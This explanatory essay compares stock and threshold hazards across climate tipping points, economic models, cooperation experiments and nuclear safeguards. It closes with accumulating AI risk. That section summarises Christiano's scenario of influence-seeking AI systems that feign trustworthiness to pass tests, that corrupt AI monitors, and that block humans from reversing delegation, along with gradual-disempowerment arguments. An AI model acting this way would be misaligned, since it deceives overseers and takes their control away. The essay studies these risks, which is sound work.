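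The physical evidence of thresholds is strongest for the ice sheets, yet they can have surprisingly little effect in such models. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) notes that a 2019 study by Nordhaus found only a small contribution from the loss of Greenland's ice. One likely reason is discounting, which gives future costs less weight. At 2 per cent a year, $100 trillion of damage 300 years from now counts as about $260 billion today. Even a certain, committed loss of ice therefore hardly affects the price if it takes thousands of years. Whether people should discount harm to distant generations at such a rate is an ethical question.

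The same review points out that a tipping point raises the carbon price most while it can still be avoided, because much of the price is an incentive to prevent or delay it. After the tipping point is crossed, that part of the price disappears, unless crossing it makes other tipping points more likely.

### When the catastrophe may already be under way

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the planner learns that a temperature is safe by reaching it. Reaching a temperature doesn't show that it is safe for the Greenland ice sheet. As Liski and Salanié put it, we might have passed the critical temperature in the 1970s or might not have reached it yet, and nobody can tell because the ice sheet responds so slowly to warming.

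In their model, the stock can trigger a catastrophe some time before the catastrophe occurs, and the planner sees only the occurrence. At any time there is therefore some probability, which they call the *legacy* of the past, that earlier emissions have already triggered a catastrophe. The hazard-rate approach is the extreme case in which the legacy is 100 per cent, while in the unknown-threshold approach it is always zero.

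Suppose that the stock has just stopped rising, that the legacy is 30 per cent and that the delay averages 100 years, with an equal chance of ending in any year. If a catastrophe is on its way, the chance that it stays hidden for another 50 years is e^(−50/100), or 61 per cent. If none is on its way, 50 quiet years are certain. The legacy after those 50 years is therefore

(0.30 × 0.61) ÷ (0.30 × 0.61 + 0.70) = 0.21

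Fifty years without any sign of trouble lowers the probability only from 30 to about 21 per cent. The table gives results for other delays and periods.

| Quiet years | Legacy if the delay averages 10 years | 100 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 14% | 28% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 21% | 29% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 14% | 29% |
| 200 | Almost zero | 5% | 28% |

If a system responds within a decade, observation soon shows whether it has crossed its threshold. But the central estimate for the loss of West Antarctica's ice is 2,000 years, so even two centuries without visible change would be almost no evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed. The legacy also depends on the path of past emissions. A rapid recent rise leaves a larger legacy than the same rise long ago, because its effects have had less time to appear. If the stock keeps rising, each new level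 adds to the legacy while the older contributions fade.

#### More caution or less

Liski and Salanié find that when a catastrophe is probably on its way, people should be more careful only if lowering the stock would make it less harmful. They compare this to skating on thin ice. After the first crack, the skater can still turn back, and the harm depends on how far from the shore the ice finally breaks.

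Their model gives the expected cost of one more tonne that stays in the air permanently:

cost = α ÷ (α + r) × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]

Here π is the legacy, D is the damage from a catastrophe, and h is the chance that the next tonne triggers one if no earlier tonne did. D′ is the amount by which an extra tonne worsens a catastrophe that is already on its way. The factor in front reduces the cost because the harm comes later. In that factor, r is the discount rate and α is one divided by the average delay. At a discount rate of 2 per cent and an average delay of 100 years, the factor is one third.

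In the $100 trillion example, h × D is $100 at 2,000 billion tonnes, and the next tonne costs $33 if there is no legacy. With a legacy of 30 per cent, the cost depends on D′, the damage an extra tonne adds to a catastrophe already under way. If D′ is zero, the cost falls to $23, because there is a 30 per cent chance that the tonne can do no further harm. If D′ is $200, the cost rises to $43. A larger legacy therefore justifies more caution when D′ is above $100 and less when it is below.

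The case for less caution is a kind of fatalism, in which the planner makes use of the good times while they last because they may end anyway. In Liski and Salanié's version of a carbon budget, such a planner emits at the maximum rate and then stops. A larger initial legacy delays the stop, and above a critical legacy the planner never stops and the catastrophe becomes certain.

If lowering the stock reduces the damage enough and the legacy is large, the best policy can be to start by lowering the stock as fast as possible. If no catastrophe follows, the legacy shrinks, and the planner eventually lets the stock rise back to its earlier maximum but no higher. A larger legacy makes the reduction deeper and longer but does not change the final level. For carbon dioxide, this policy may be impossible, because lowering the stock quickly would mean removing the gas from the air on a vast scale.

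Two features of the climate count against the fatalistic case. First, exceeding the threshold even briefly makes the catastrophe inevitable in the model, but in simulations of Greenland, much of the ice survived a temporary overshoot if the temperature came down within a few centuries. Lower emissions might then prevent the catastrophe as well as soften it, which amounts to a large D′. Second, the model has only one threshold, whereas Antarctica alone has many, so even if the ice around Thwaites Glacier is probably lost, there is still a reason to avoid losing the ice in the Wilkes basin.

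Liski and Salanié describe their climate examples as stylized, and for convenience they assume that the delay does not depend on the stock, although an ice sheet melts faster in a warmer world. Their central point does not rely on these details. Two planners with the same values and the same stock of carbon dioxide can have good reasons to choose different policies if the stock grew at different speeds or if they disagree about what it has already triggered.

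### A game with ten players

A single planner counts the whole expected cost of $50 per tonne, while a country that bears one twentieth of the damage counts $2.50, unless it cares about other countries. This difference can disappear when the location of a threshold is known exactly, because a country whose extra tonnes would certainly tip the system faces its full share of the $100 trillion. In an experiment published in 2014, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how precise that knowledge has to be. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the experiment in detail.

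Five hundred students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions, up to ten at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought by anyone in the group paid each player €0.05. Each player also had another €20 and lost €15 of it if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold. The players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions. Neither was binding, and each player then chose once how many chips to buy.

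With a known threshold of 150 chips, each player's fair share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which cost €6 in total. If the other nine players buy their shares, a player who buys nothing saves €6 but loses €15, so it pays to contribute. If nobody buys chips, that outcome is also stable, because one player alone can supply only 20. The players then have to agree on the better outcome and trust one another enough to reach it.

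When the threshold is uncertain, one more chip only improves the odds. If the threshold can lie anywhere in a range of W chips, each chip within the range reduces a player's expected loss by €15 ÷ W. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays, an expensive chip is worth buying only if

15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that W can be no larger than 15/(1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg chose ranges on both sides of this dividing line.

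| Threshold | Width of range | Value of one more chip to the buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Depends on the others | 80% |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.20 | 0% |

If a group has agreed to buy 155 chips and the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a player who drops one expensive chip saves €1 but gives up €1.55, so the agreement holds. If the range is 140 to 160 and the group has agreed on 160 chips, the same player saves €1 and gives up only €0.80. Every player has this incentive to cut back, and it does not weaken as the total falls through the range. Once players expect the others to cut back, the chance of reaching the threshold disappears, and so does the main reason to buy any chips.

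The group would still gain from paying. One more chip costs €1 and is worth €8 to the ten players together when the threshold range is 140 to 160, and €2 even in the widest range. Cooperation collapses because each buyer receives only a tenth of the benefit. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a coordination problem into a free-rider problem, which is the usual difficulty with a stock hazard.

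Each treatment had only ten groups, so the percentages are rough. Hurlstone and colleagues also calculated the average chance that a group's purchases would have met a randomly drawn threshold. It was 75 per cent for the range from 145 to 155 and about zero for the widest range. The difference between the two sides of the line is much too large to be due to chance.

Barrett and Dannenberg reported in 2012 that uncertainty about the size of the damage matters far less. The incentives explain why. Suppose the loss in this game could be anything from €10 to €20, with the threshold fixed at 150. The expected loss is still €15, and even the smallest loss is more than the €6 cost of a fair share. Each player's contribution still decides whether the group succeeds. Better estimates of the damage would therefore improve cooperation less than better estimates of the threshold, at least while the expected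 damage is large.

In other experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review, groups still contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when the damage was purely gradual.

### Warnings in the middle of a game

Real governments negotiate repeatedly, and any warning would reach them after years of uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues built this into a ten-round game with 240 students and staff at an Australian university. Groups of six had to put at least a threshold amount into a common account or lose 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it lay in a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

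The average chance of avoiding the loss was 90 per cent with a known threshold and 42 per cent with an uncertain one. The vague warning did not help, and the chance after it was 38 per cent. After the precise warning the chance was 61 per cent, but with ten groups per treatment this increase was not statistically significant. Contributions did rise clearly, to an average of $124. A total of $132, or $22 from each player, would have guaranteed safety, but only a fifth of the groups contributed that much.

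Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty does less damage in a repeated game than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single round, where almost no group succeeded with the widest range. Part of the difference comes from the ranges themselves. A group that pays $101 out of a possible $240 has a 42 per cent chance of success when the range starts at zero, while a group that buys 100 chips has almost no chance when the range runs from 100 to 200.

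In a larger follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) tested what happens when a warning also reveals that the threshold is closer than people thought. They recruited 750 adults online and put them in 150 groups of five. Each player received 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining tokens.

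In four of the six treatments, groups had the same information throughout: the threshold was exactly 100 tokens, between 50 and 150, exactly 150, or between 100 and 200. In the other two, groups were first told that it was between 50 and 150. At half-time they learned that it now lay between 135 and 165 in one treatment, and between 145 and 155 in the other. Players must do more to avoid a catastrophe when the threshold is higher, so a higher threshold corresponds to a lower critical temperature. The experimenters tentatively compare 100 tokens with the 2°C limit and 150 tokens with 1.5°C.

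| Information about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 from the start | 64% |
| 100–200 from the start | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 36% |

Both warnings sharply increased contributions in the second half. After the more precise warning, every group reached 100 tokens, compared with 80 per cent of the groups that faced the range from 50 to 150 throughout. But neither warning made groups significantly more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that had known the range from 100 to 200 all along.

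The rules left little room to catch up. Five players could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had contributed about 60 by the halfway point, as theory predicts for cooperative players with the original range, needed 90 of those 100. Contributions had to add up over time, much as emission cuts do, and after a warning players could use only the rounds that remained.

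Even with a known threshold of 150 tokens, more than a third of the groups failed, whereas all groups succeeded when it was 100. The payoffs may help explain this. Success leaves each player an average of 20 when the threshold is 100 tokens, but only 10 when it is 150. A player who contributes nothing in a group that fails keeps 4. Removing the uncertainty helps less when avoiding the catastrophe takes most of what players have to lose.

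### From players to governments

These games test incentives under controlled conditions, but they cannot measure how governments would behave. The players were students, university staff or people recruited online, playing for small sums on their own behalf. Governments answer to voters and industries, can threaten trade measures or offer payments, and have dealt with one another for decades. They also differ enormously in wealth and emissions, whereas games with equal players had no rich players to make up for poor ones. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues with rich and poor players, pledges greatly improved the chance of success because the rich could signal that they would pay more.

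The games' numbers do not carry over to the real climate either. A range from 145 to 155 chips locates the threshold to within about 3 per cent, or 0.05°C for a threshold of 1.5°C. Greenland's estimated range is 2.6 degrees wide. But the dividing line of 15.8 chips depends on the payoffs. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation could in theory survive a range of 100 chips. Nobody knows the corresponding payoff ratio for states, and Hurlstone and colleagues warn that matching the settings of such games to the real climate is extremely difficult. The precise warnings in the games are also more reliable than any that science can now offer. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that the usual signals may have other explanations.

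The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because it follows from the incentives and has appeared in both single-round and repeated games. A vague threshold gives each party a weaker reason to act than a precise one, even when the expected damage is the same. The games probably make cooperation look too easy in one respect. Players learned the outcome within minutes of their last contribution and bore any loss themselves, whereas a government that helps to tip an ice sheet may leave office centuries before most of the damage occurs.

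## Whether tipping elements undo the distinction between stock and threshold hazards

A hazard can be both a stock hazard and a threshold hazard, because "stock" describes the cause of the harm and "threshold" describes how the harm responds to it. Tipping elements therefore don't undo the distinction, even though accumulated carbon dioxide can cause both steadily growing harm and sudden or self-sustaining change. Similarly, a river behind a levee is a threshold hazard, even though the water reaches the top of the levee by accumulating.

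### Five questions about a hazard

Stock and threshold hazards usually differ in several ways at once, and five questions separate these differences:

1. Does the harm depend on an accumulated amount, on the present level of something or on how fast it changes?
2. Does the harm grow smoothly or jump?
3. Can people reverse it?
4. Can anyone see the crossing when it happens?
5. Does an agent choose to cause it?

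The harm from smoking accumulates, grows fairly smoothly, is hard to reverse and crosses no visible threshold, and no smoker wants it. The harm from a missile attack comes all at once, everyone sees it, and someone has chosen it. These properties often occur in other combinations, though the two familiar cases make them seem to belong together. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven supposed cases of tipping, from magnets and epidemics to lakes and segregated neighbourhoods, and found that abruptness, irreversibility and early warning do not all carry over from one field to another.

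The climate systems in the table also give mixed answers.

| | AMOC | Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets | South Asian monsoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Level of carbon dioxide and its rate of increase | Level and duration of warming, and in East Antarctica also its rate | Present aerosol emissions and the level of carbon dioxide |
| Response | Collapse within about a century in some models, proportional weakening in others | Large jump in the eventual ice loss, spread over centuries or millennia | Smooth in the best available test, with a jump in some simple models |
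| Reversal | Prompt in some models, absent in others | Only in a much colder climate, or after a brief overshoot | Probably within a year or two |
| Visibility of a crossing | Probably only decades later | Possibly only centuries later | Within a season or two |
| Chosen by an agent | No | No | No |

None of the three matches the missile attack, and only the monsoon's response to carbon dioxide comes close to a plain stock hazard. The AMOC's classification is the least certain because, as Lohmann notes, the collapses in climate models may be true shifts between two stable states or only a temporary response to the forcing. How smoothly the ice sheets respond depends on whether one measures eventual ice loss or yearly sea-level rise.

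### Two more mixed cases

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a stock because they stay in the air for decades or longer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Early models predicted a slow, modest loss. But in 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third in about a decade.

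The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of clouds that form in the very cold air above Antarctica in winter. These reactions turn fairly harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. The most important cycle begins when two molecules of chlorine monoxide meet, so the rate of ozone loss grows roughly with the square of the amount of reactive chlorine. If the loss grew exactly with the square, the first half of the chlorine build-up would cause a quarter of the final damage.

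The ozone hole was a surprise, but nothing suggests that it required a tipping point. The Antarctic winter was cold enough for the clouds long before people made CFCs. The hole also closes each year as ozone-rich air flows in, and it is slowly shrinking now that countries have phased out most CFCs. A stock hazard can therefore exceed forecasts simply because forecasters missed a process.

A nuclear weapon is a threshold hazard that depends on a stock of fissile material, mainly plutonium or uranium-235. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that when a neutron splits one of these nuclei, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes 0.9 more on average, one fission leads to a total of 10 and the reaction dies out. At 0.99 the total is 100, and at 1 the reaction sustains itself. A self-reinforcing feedback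 in the climate sustains itself under the same condition.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear material, expresses the threshold as a "significant quantity". Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The main values are:

- 8 kg of plutonium
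- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first

These amounts are larger than those in a finished weapon because they allow for losses during processing. They also differ from critical masses, which are the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. A critical mass depends on the material's shape and density, so a weapon can cross the threshold by compressing the material it already has.

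People dispute this threshold too. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, or roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

IAEA inspectors treat nuclear material as both a stock and a threshold. They look for "abrupt diversion", in which a state removes a significant quantity at once, and "protracted diversion", in which small removals add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. A state that took 0.7 kg of plutonium a month would have 8.4 kg after a year, which is enough for a weapon by the IAEA's measure, although no single month's removal would be.

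Tipping elements count strongly against sorting hazards into two exclusive kinds, stock and threshold. The argument is stronger still when nobody knows where a threshold lies, because the expected damage from crossing it can then rise smoothly with each tonne emitted, as it does in the economic models.

### What the distinction still explains

The distinction between stock and threshold hazards still holds if the terms describe separate properties, because each property affects what people can do. CFCs persist in the atmosphere, so ozone recovers slowly after a phase-out. Ozone's response to chlorine has no known threshold, so each reduction in chlorine can still help. Labeling a hazard only "stock" or "threshold" would leave out some of this information.

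The largest difference between climate and many other threshold hazards is that the others involve an agent. A state that wants a weapon accumulates plutonium in order to cross the threshold, and it may try to hide this. The IAEA's glossary lists methods of concealment such as falsifying records, borrowing material from another facility during an inspection and replacing fuel assemblies with dummies. Scientists may fail to see an ice sheet cross its threshold only because ice responds slowly and measurements are sparse. An intelligent opponent, whether a government, a terrorist group or possibly an AI system, can study how it is being measured and change its methods.

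Knowing the threshold precisely also has different effects in climate policy and weapons control. In the laboratory games, a precise threshold helped because every player wanted to avoid crossing it. A precise figure for the smallest workable amount of plutonium would help inspectors, but it could also help someone trying to build a weapon. The threat of detection can deter a state from building one, but threats have no effect on a glacier, so climate policy has to influence the people whose emissions warm it.

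Those people do have conflicting interests, and some profit from delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), offers a useful way to separate such conflicts from deliberate destruction. He describes technologies that could devastate civilization, which he defines as killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He sorts these dangers by who would cause the damage and why:

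| Type | Who causes the damage | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few individuals or small groups with destructive aims, once mass destruction becomes easy | Nuclear weapons that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors with incentives to use a destructive ability | A nuclear war in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation |
| Type-2b | A great many actors who each do slight damage for ordinary reasons | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
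| Type-0 | Actors who would go ahead even if well coordinated, because they do not know the risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Climate change has the incentives of Type-2b, though Bostrom's example is far more severe, with perhaps 15 or 20°C of warming. In one version of his example, greenhouse gases build up gradually and do little visible harm until "temperatures shoot up abruptly". Bostrom still classes this version as Type-2b, because a threshold in the climate does not change who emits or why. CFCs were partly a Type-0 problem on a smaller scale, since manufacturers first adopted them without knowing they could damage ozone. Once the danger was known, the remaining problem was getting many producers and users to stop, which is a Type-2b problem.

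The types also explain why reducing a stock is not always the best remedy. During the Cold War, many strategists thought that missiles on submarines made nuclear war less likely, because an attacker could not expect to destroy them all and so had less reason to strike first. Adding weapons may therefore have reduced the risk of nuclear war, even as it increased the damage a war could do. Adding carbon dioxide cannot reduce the risk of tipping in this way, because deterrence depends on someone weighing the consequences of acting.

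### The dispute over the term "tipping point"

Some climate researchers would rather stop using tipping points as a general framework. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025) that the framework groups unlike things together. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and amplifies itself, but it is not abrupt on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice, the first proposed climate tipping point, seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying.

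Kopp and colleagues question whether the AMOC has a threshold in the usual sense. If a certain level of forcing always caused a collapse, the AMOC should collapse in either all or none of the simulations with identical greenhouse gas concentrations, even if nobody knew the critical level. In the NASA model, it collapsed in some runs but not in others. They conclude that the AMOC may well have two possible futures, but that no single level of forcing separates them.

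They also think uncertain thresholds make poor policy targets. The estimated range for the AMOC's threshold alone is more than six degrees wide. If scientists instead knew that 1.50°C of sustained warming would commit the world to losing its ice sheets and coral reefs, governments would have a strong reason to stop at 1.49°C, and might even consider emergency measures such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

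The 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement is a political benchmark based on many kinds of harm, yet people often mistake it for a physical threshold. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys in which this confusion was common among participants in the 2017 climate negotiations. If the world soon passes 1.5°C and nothing dramatic happens, people may trust later warnings less, and those who believe catastrophe is now certain may give up. *There Is No Climate Tipping Point*, an opinion piece from the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, adds that journalists often report the worst outcome from a range as if it were the main finding.

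#### The replies

Timothy Lenton, who led the 2008 paper that set the standard vocabulary, told the news site Grist in December 2024 that Kopp and colleagues had misrepresented efforts to clarify the term. He said that "tipping points are real and are well established" and that readers might wrongly conclude that they do not exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks.

Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, including Lenton, answer the charge of vagueness more fully in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026). They say tipping requires a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence, and they count a change that lacks one of these as important but not strictly as tipping. In their account, a threshold need not be a single number. The Amazon rainforest's stability depends on at least temperature, rainfall, the intensity of the dry season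 and deforestation, so its critical temperature depends on the other three. Mathematically, the threshold is a surface, and some of the range in published temperatures may reflect real variation with these conditions as well as scientific ignorance.

Abrams and colleagues also defend the word "abrupt" for ice sheets, because a collapse over millennia is fast compared with the time the ice sheets took to form. Their usage is consistent, but it supports Kopp and colleagues' complaint about communication, since few people would call a change over several thousand years abrupt.

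Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, accept more of the criticism. They argue that abruptness and irreversibility are neither necessary nor sufficient for tipping. They also distinguish crossing a threshold from the tipping event, since one can happen without the other. They propose defining a tipping event as a lasting, disproportionate change driven by a self-amplifying feedback.

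To test for such an event, Börner and Dijkstra compare a system with a model that responds in proportion to the forcing after a delay. The simplest version is

m dx/dt = −(x − x₀) + βF

Here x is the condition of the system, x₀ its resting value without forcing, F the forcing, β the strength of the response and m the time the system takes to respond. The system may have tipped if this model fits well at first but then permanently stops fitting, the system settles into a new pattern that a recalibrated model can describe, and researchers can trace the change to a feedback.

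The equation also shows why apparent irreversibility can be misleading evidence of a threshold. Suppose m is 100 years, x₀ is 0 and β is 1, and the forcing rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a century, then falls back to 0 over the next. When the forcing passes 0.5, x is 0.11 on the way up and 0.51 on the way down. This looks like hysteresis, although the model has no threshold. When the forcing returns to 0, x is still 0.40, but it falls to 0.02 after another three centuries, whereas a system that had tipped could stay changed indefinitely.

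Börner and Dijkstra applied the test to the AMOC in CESM, using a version of the equation that allows for natural swings. With 0.18 Sv of added fresh water, a model fitted to the intermediate-emissions run described the circulation's weakening and recovery fairly well. Under high emissions, the same model underestimated the weakening by more than 5 Sv, and the gap did not close. They therefore classify only the high-emissions run as tipping.

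The test has two practical weaknesses. Researchers can apply it only after they have seen whether the change lasts, and the result depends on the model they compare with. In four runs with 0.45 Sv of fresh water, researchers could not tell the tipping cases from the others using a model with swings over decades, but they classified all four correctly using one with swings over centuries.

#### Where the two sides still differ

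The papers disagree less about the physics than their titles suggest. Kopp and colleagues recommend describing abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification separately, which is close to what Börner and Dijkstra do. The differing outcomes in the NASA model also fit Börner and Dijkstra's account, in which the relevant boundary lies between states of the ocean, so two runs with the same forcing can lie on opposite sides of it. Kopp and colleagues are right that a single critical temperature can be misleading, but their argument does not show that the AMOC cannot tip.

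There is much less evidence about communication. Kopp and colleagues cite a British survey in which people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general and were more doubtful that society could respond to them effectively. But they also cite an experiment in which people who read about tipping points felt no less able to control climate change than people who read about gradual warming. They suggest that the term encourages fatalism, but as a hypothesis to test. Lenton's view rests on personal experience. The laboratory games give each side some support, since they suggest that an uncertain threshold motivates people less than a known one but more than purely gradual harm.

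The two sides also disagree about policy. The policy part of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025 says governments cannot deal with tipping risks just by speeding up existing efforts, and calls for a new approach to governing the effects of tipping. Kopp and colleagues would ask what a government would do differently if it knew that a tipping point was near. For ice sheets, some coastal planners already prepare for very high seas without special rules for tipping points. For most other systems, the only proposals beyond faster emission cuts are large-scale interventions in the climate or the ice.

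That is a good test, but it leaves out the path of emissions. A government concerned about tipping would have reason to prefer, of two paths with the same eventual total, the one with slower warming and a lower, shorter peak.

### What a hidden threshold changes in practice

A smooth record is less reassuring if the stock may have a hidden threshold. In the worked example of how slow build-up causes sudden change, the system's condition falls from 1.19 to 1.00 as the stock rises from 0 to 0.5. A straight line through those points predicts 0.85 at a stock of 0.89, but the system ends up at −1.16. The record before the threshold was accurate but described only one of the two stable states. The ozone hole shows that a smooth record can also mislead without a tipping point, if the response grows faster than the stock or the forecast omits a process.

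A tipping element also makes delay more harmful. With a plain stock hazard, people who add too much can in principle undo most of the effect by removing a similar amount, even if that is expensive. In the worked example, the last 0.01 of stock tips the system, and once it has settled in its lower state, people would have to remove nearly 80 times that amount to bring it back. Waiting for clear evidence adds to the risk, because the evidence may arrive only after the system has tipped.

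Each tonne of emissions avoided still helps. Before a threshold is crossed, avoiding a tonne lowers the chance of crossing it. Afterwards, each further tonne still does ordinary damage, and it may speed up the change already under way or help to tip another system. Kopp and colleagues also conclude, without relying on thresholds, that "every fraction of a degree of warming matters".

This would hold less firmly if the stock threatened only one kind of harm and the threshold were known. By the IAEA's measure, a state with 20 kg of plutonium has enough for two weapons. Removing 3 kg still leaves enough for two, while removing 5 kg leaves enough for only one. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, also causes gradual damage and may tip several systems at unknown levels, so no one can identify tonnes that would make no difference.

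## AI risk that builds up through deployment

Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous gradually, as carbon dioxide has, without any single step looking catastrophic. As companies and governments hand more work to AI systems, people may come to depend on them in ways that are harmful and hard to undo. Other researchers expect the danger to come from one very capable system, however widely people use other systems. A third group thinks adoption will be slow enough for society to adjust.

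### Three accounts of accumulating risk

#### Weakened institutions

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh compares harm from AI to greenhouse gases. She argues that it could build up in the same way to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive.

In her account, damage accumulates from many ordinary harms: disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, job losses and violations of rights. Society could recover from any one of them, but together they weaken its ability to absorb shocks. Some also reinforce themselves. If a government watches its citizens more closely, they may resist, and the government may respond with still more surveillance.

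The threshold is the point at which institutions have become so weak that a shock they would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. A cyberattack then blacks out large parts of three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments busy with crises at home cannot organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

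The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's argument is the step from collapse to permanent collapse. Earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, but she argues that today's world is far more tightly connected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Tight connections explain how a crisis could spread, but not why recovery would be impossible. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, partly because countries could trade and share vaccines.

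#### Correlated automation failure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two connected problems in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first is that developers train AI systems by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise a person's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. As AI systems make more decisions, the measured results keep improving while the things they were supposed to represent get worse. People do become richer for a while, and they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

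The second problem is that some AI systems may seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because performing well would get it deployed. Testing for trustworthy behaviour would not necessarily remove it, since a system that is good at appearing trustworthy could also pass.

In this account, society's reliance on automation and the influence of AI systems within society both accumulate. Influence helps a system gain more influence. People would also need AI to monitor systems more sophisticated than humans, and the monitoring systems could develop the same fault as the systems they monitor.

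Christiano puts the threshold at the point where "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Until then, people can shut down a system that misbehaves, so an influence-seeking system does better by being useful. That incentive disappears once the threshold is crossed. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might then make some automated systems fail, and others would fail in turn because they would face conditions they had never encountered in training.

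The risk depends on whether failures are correlated as well as on the number of systems. Suppose a country relies on 1,000 automated systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, so that an average of 10 fail each year. If they fail independently, the number is close to 10 in most years, and the chance that 100 fail together is practically zero. If they all share one hidden flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of being triggered each year, all 1,000 fail at once about once in 100 years, and none fail in the other years.

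Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point about safety measures, which developers often combine in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Three measures that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases will together miss only 0.1 per cent if their failures are independent, but still 10 per cent if they all miss the same cases.

Recovery would be difficult because the influence-seeking systems would still exist after the crisis, and people would have few other ways to get the work done. In a later interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. In that society, people would have no alternative workforce, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

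#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, they would lose their wages, and with them their influence as consumers, and could no longer strike effectively. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to represent its citizens.

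Here the share of work and decisions that no longer involve people accumulates. Competition drives the change, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. Three feedbacks could then strengthen it:

- Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
- People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to automate.
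- Governments could use AI to influence their citizens, which would make it harder for people to organize against the change.

Kulveit and colleagues give no number for the threshold, but they describe the final state as one in which people cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In a milder version, people remain comfortable while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. In a more severe version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI companies and systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" because people would no longer have the economic and political power to reverse it, and a country that gave up AI alone would fall behind its rivals.

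*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. That makes the threshold even harder to define than the AMOC's, because AMOC researchers agree that they are measuring a flow of water.

### The opposing views

#### One system crosses a capability threshold

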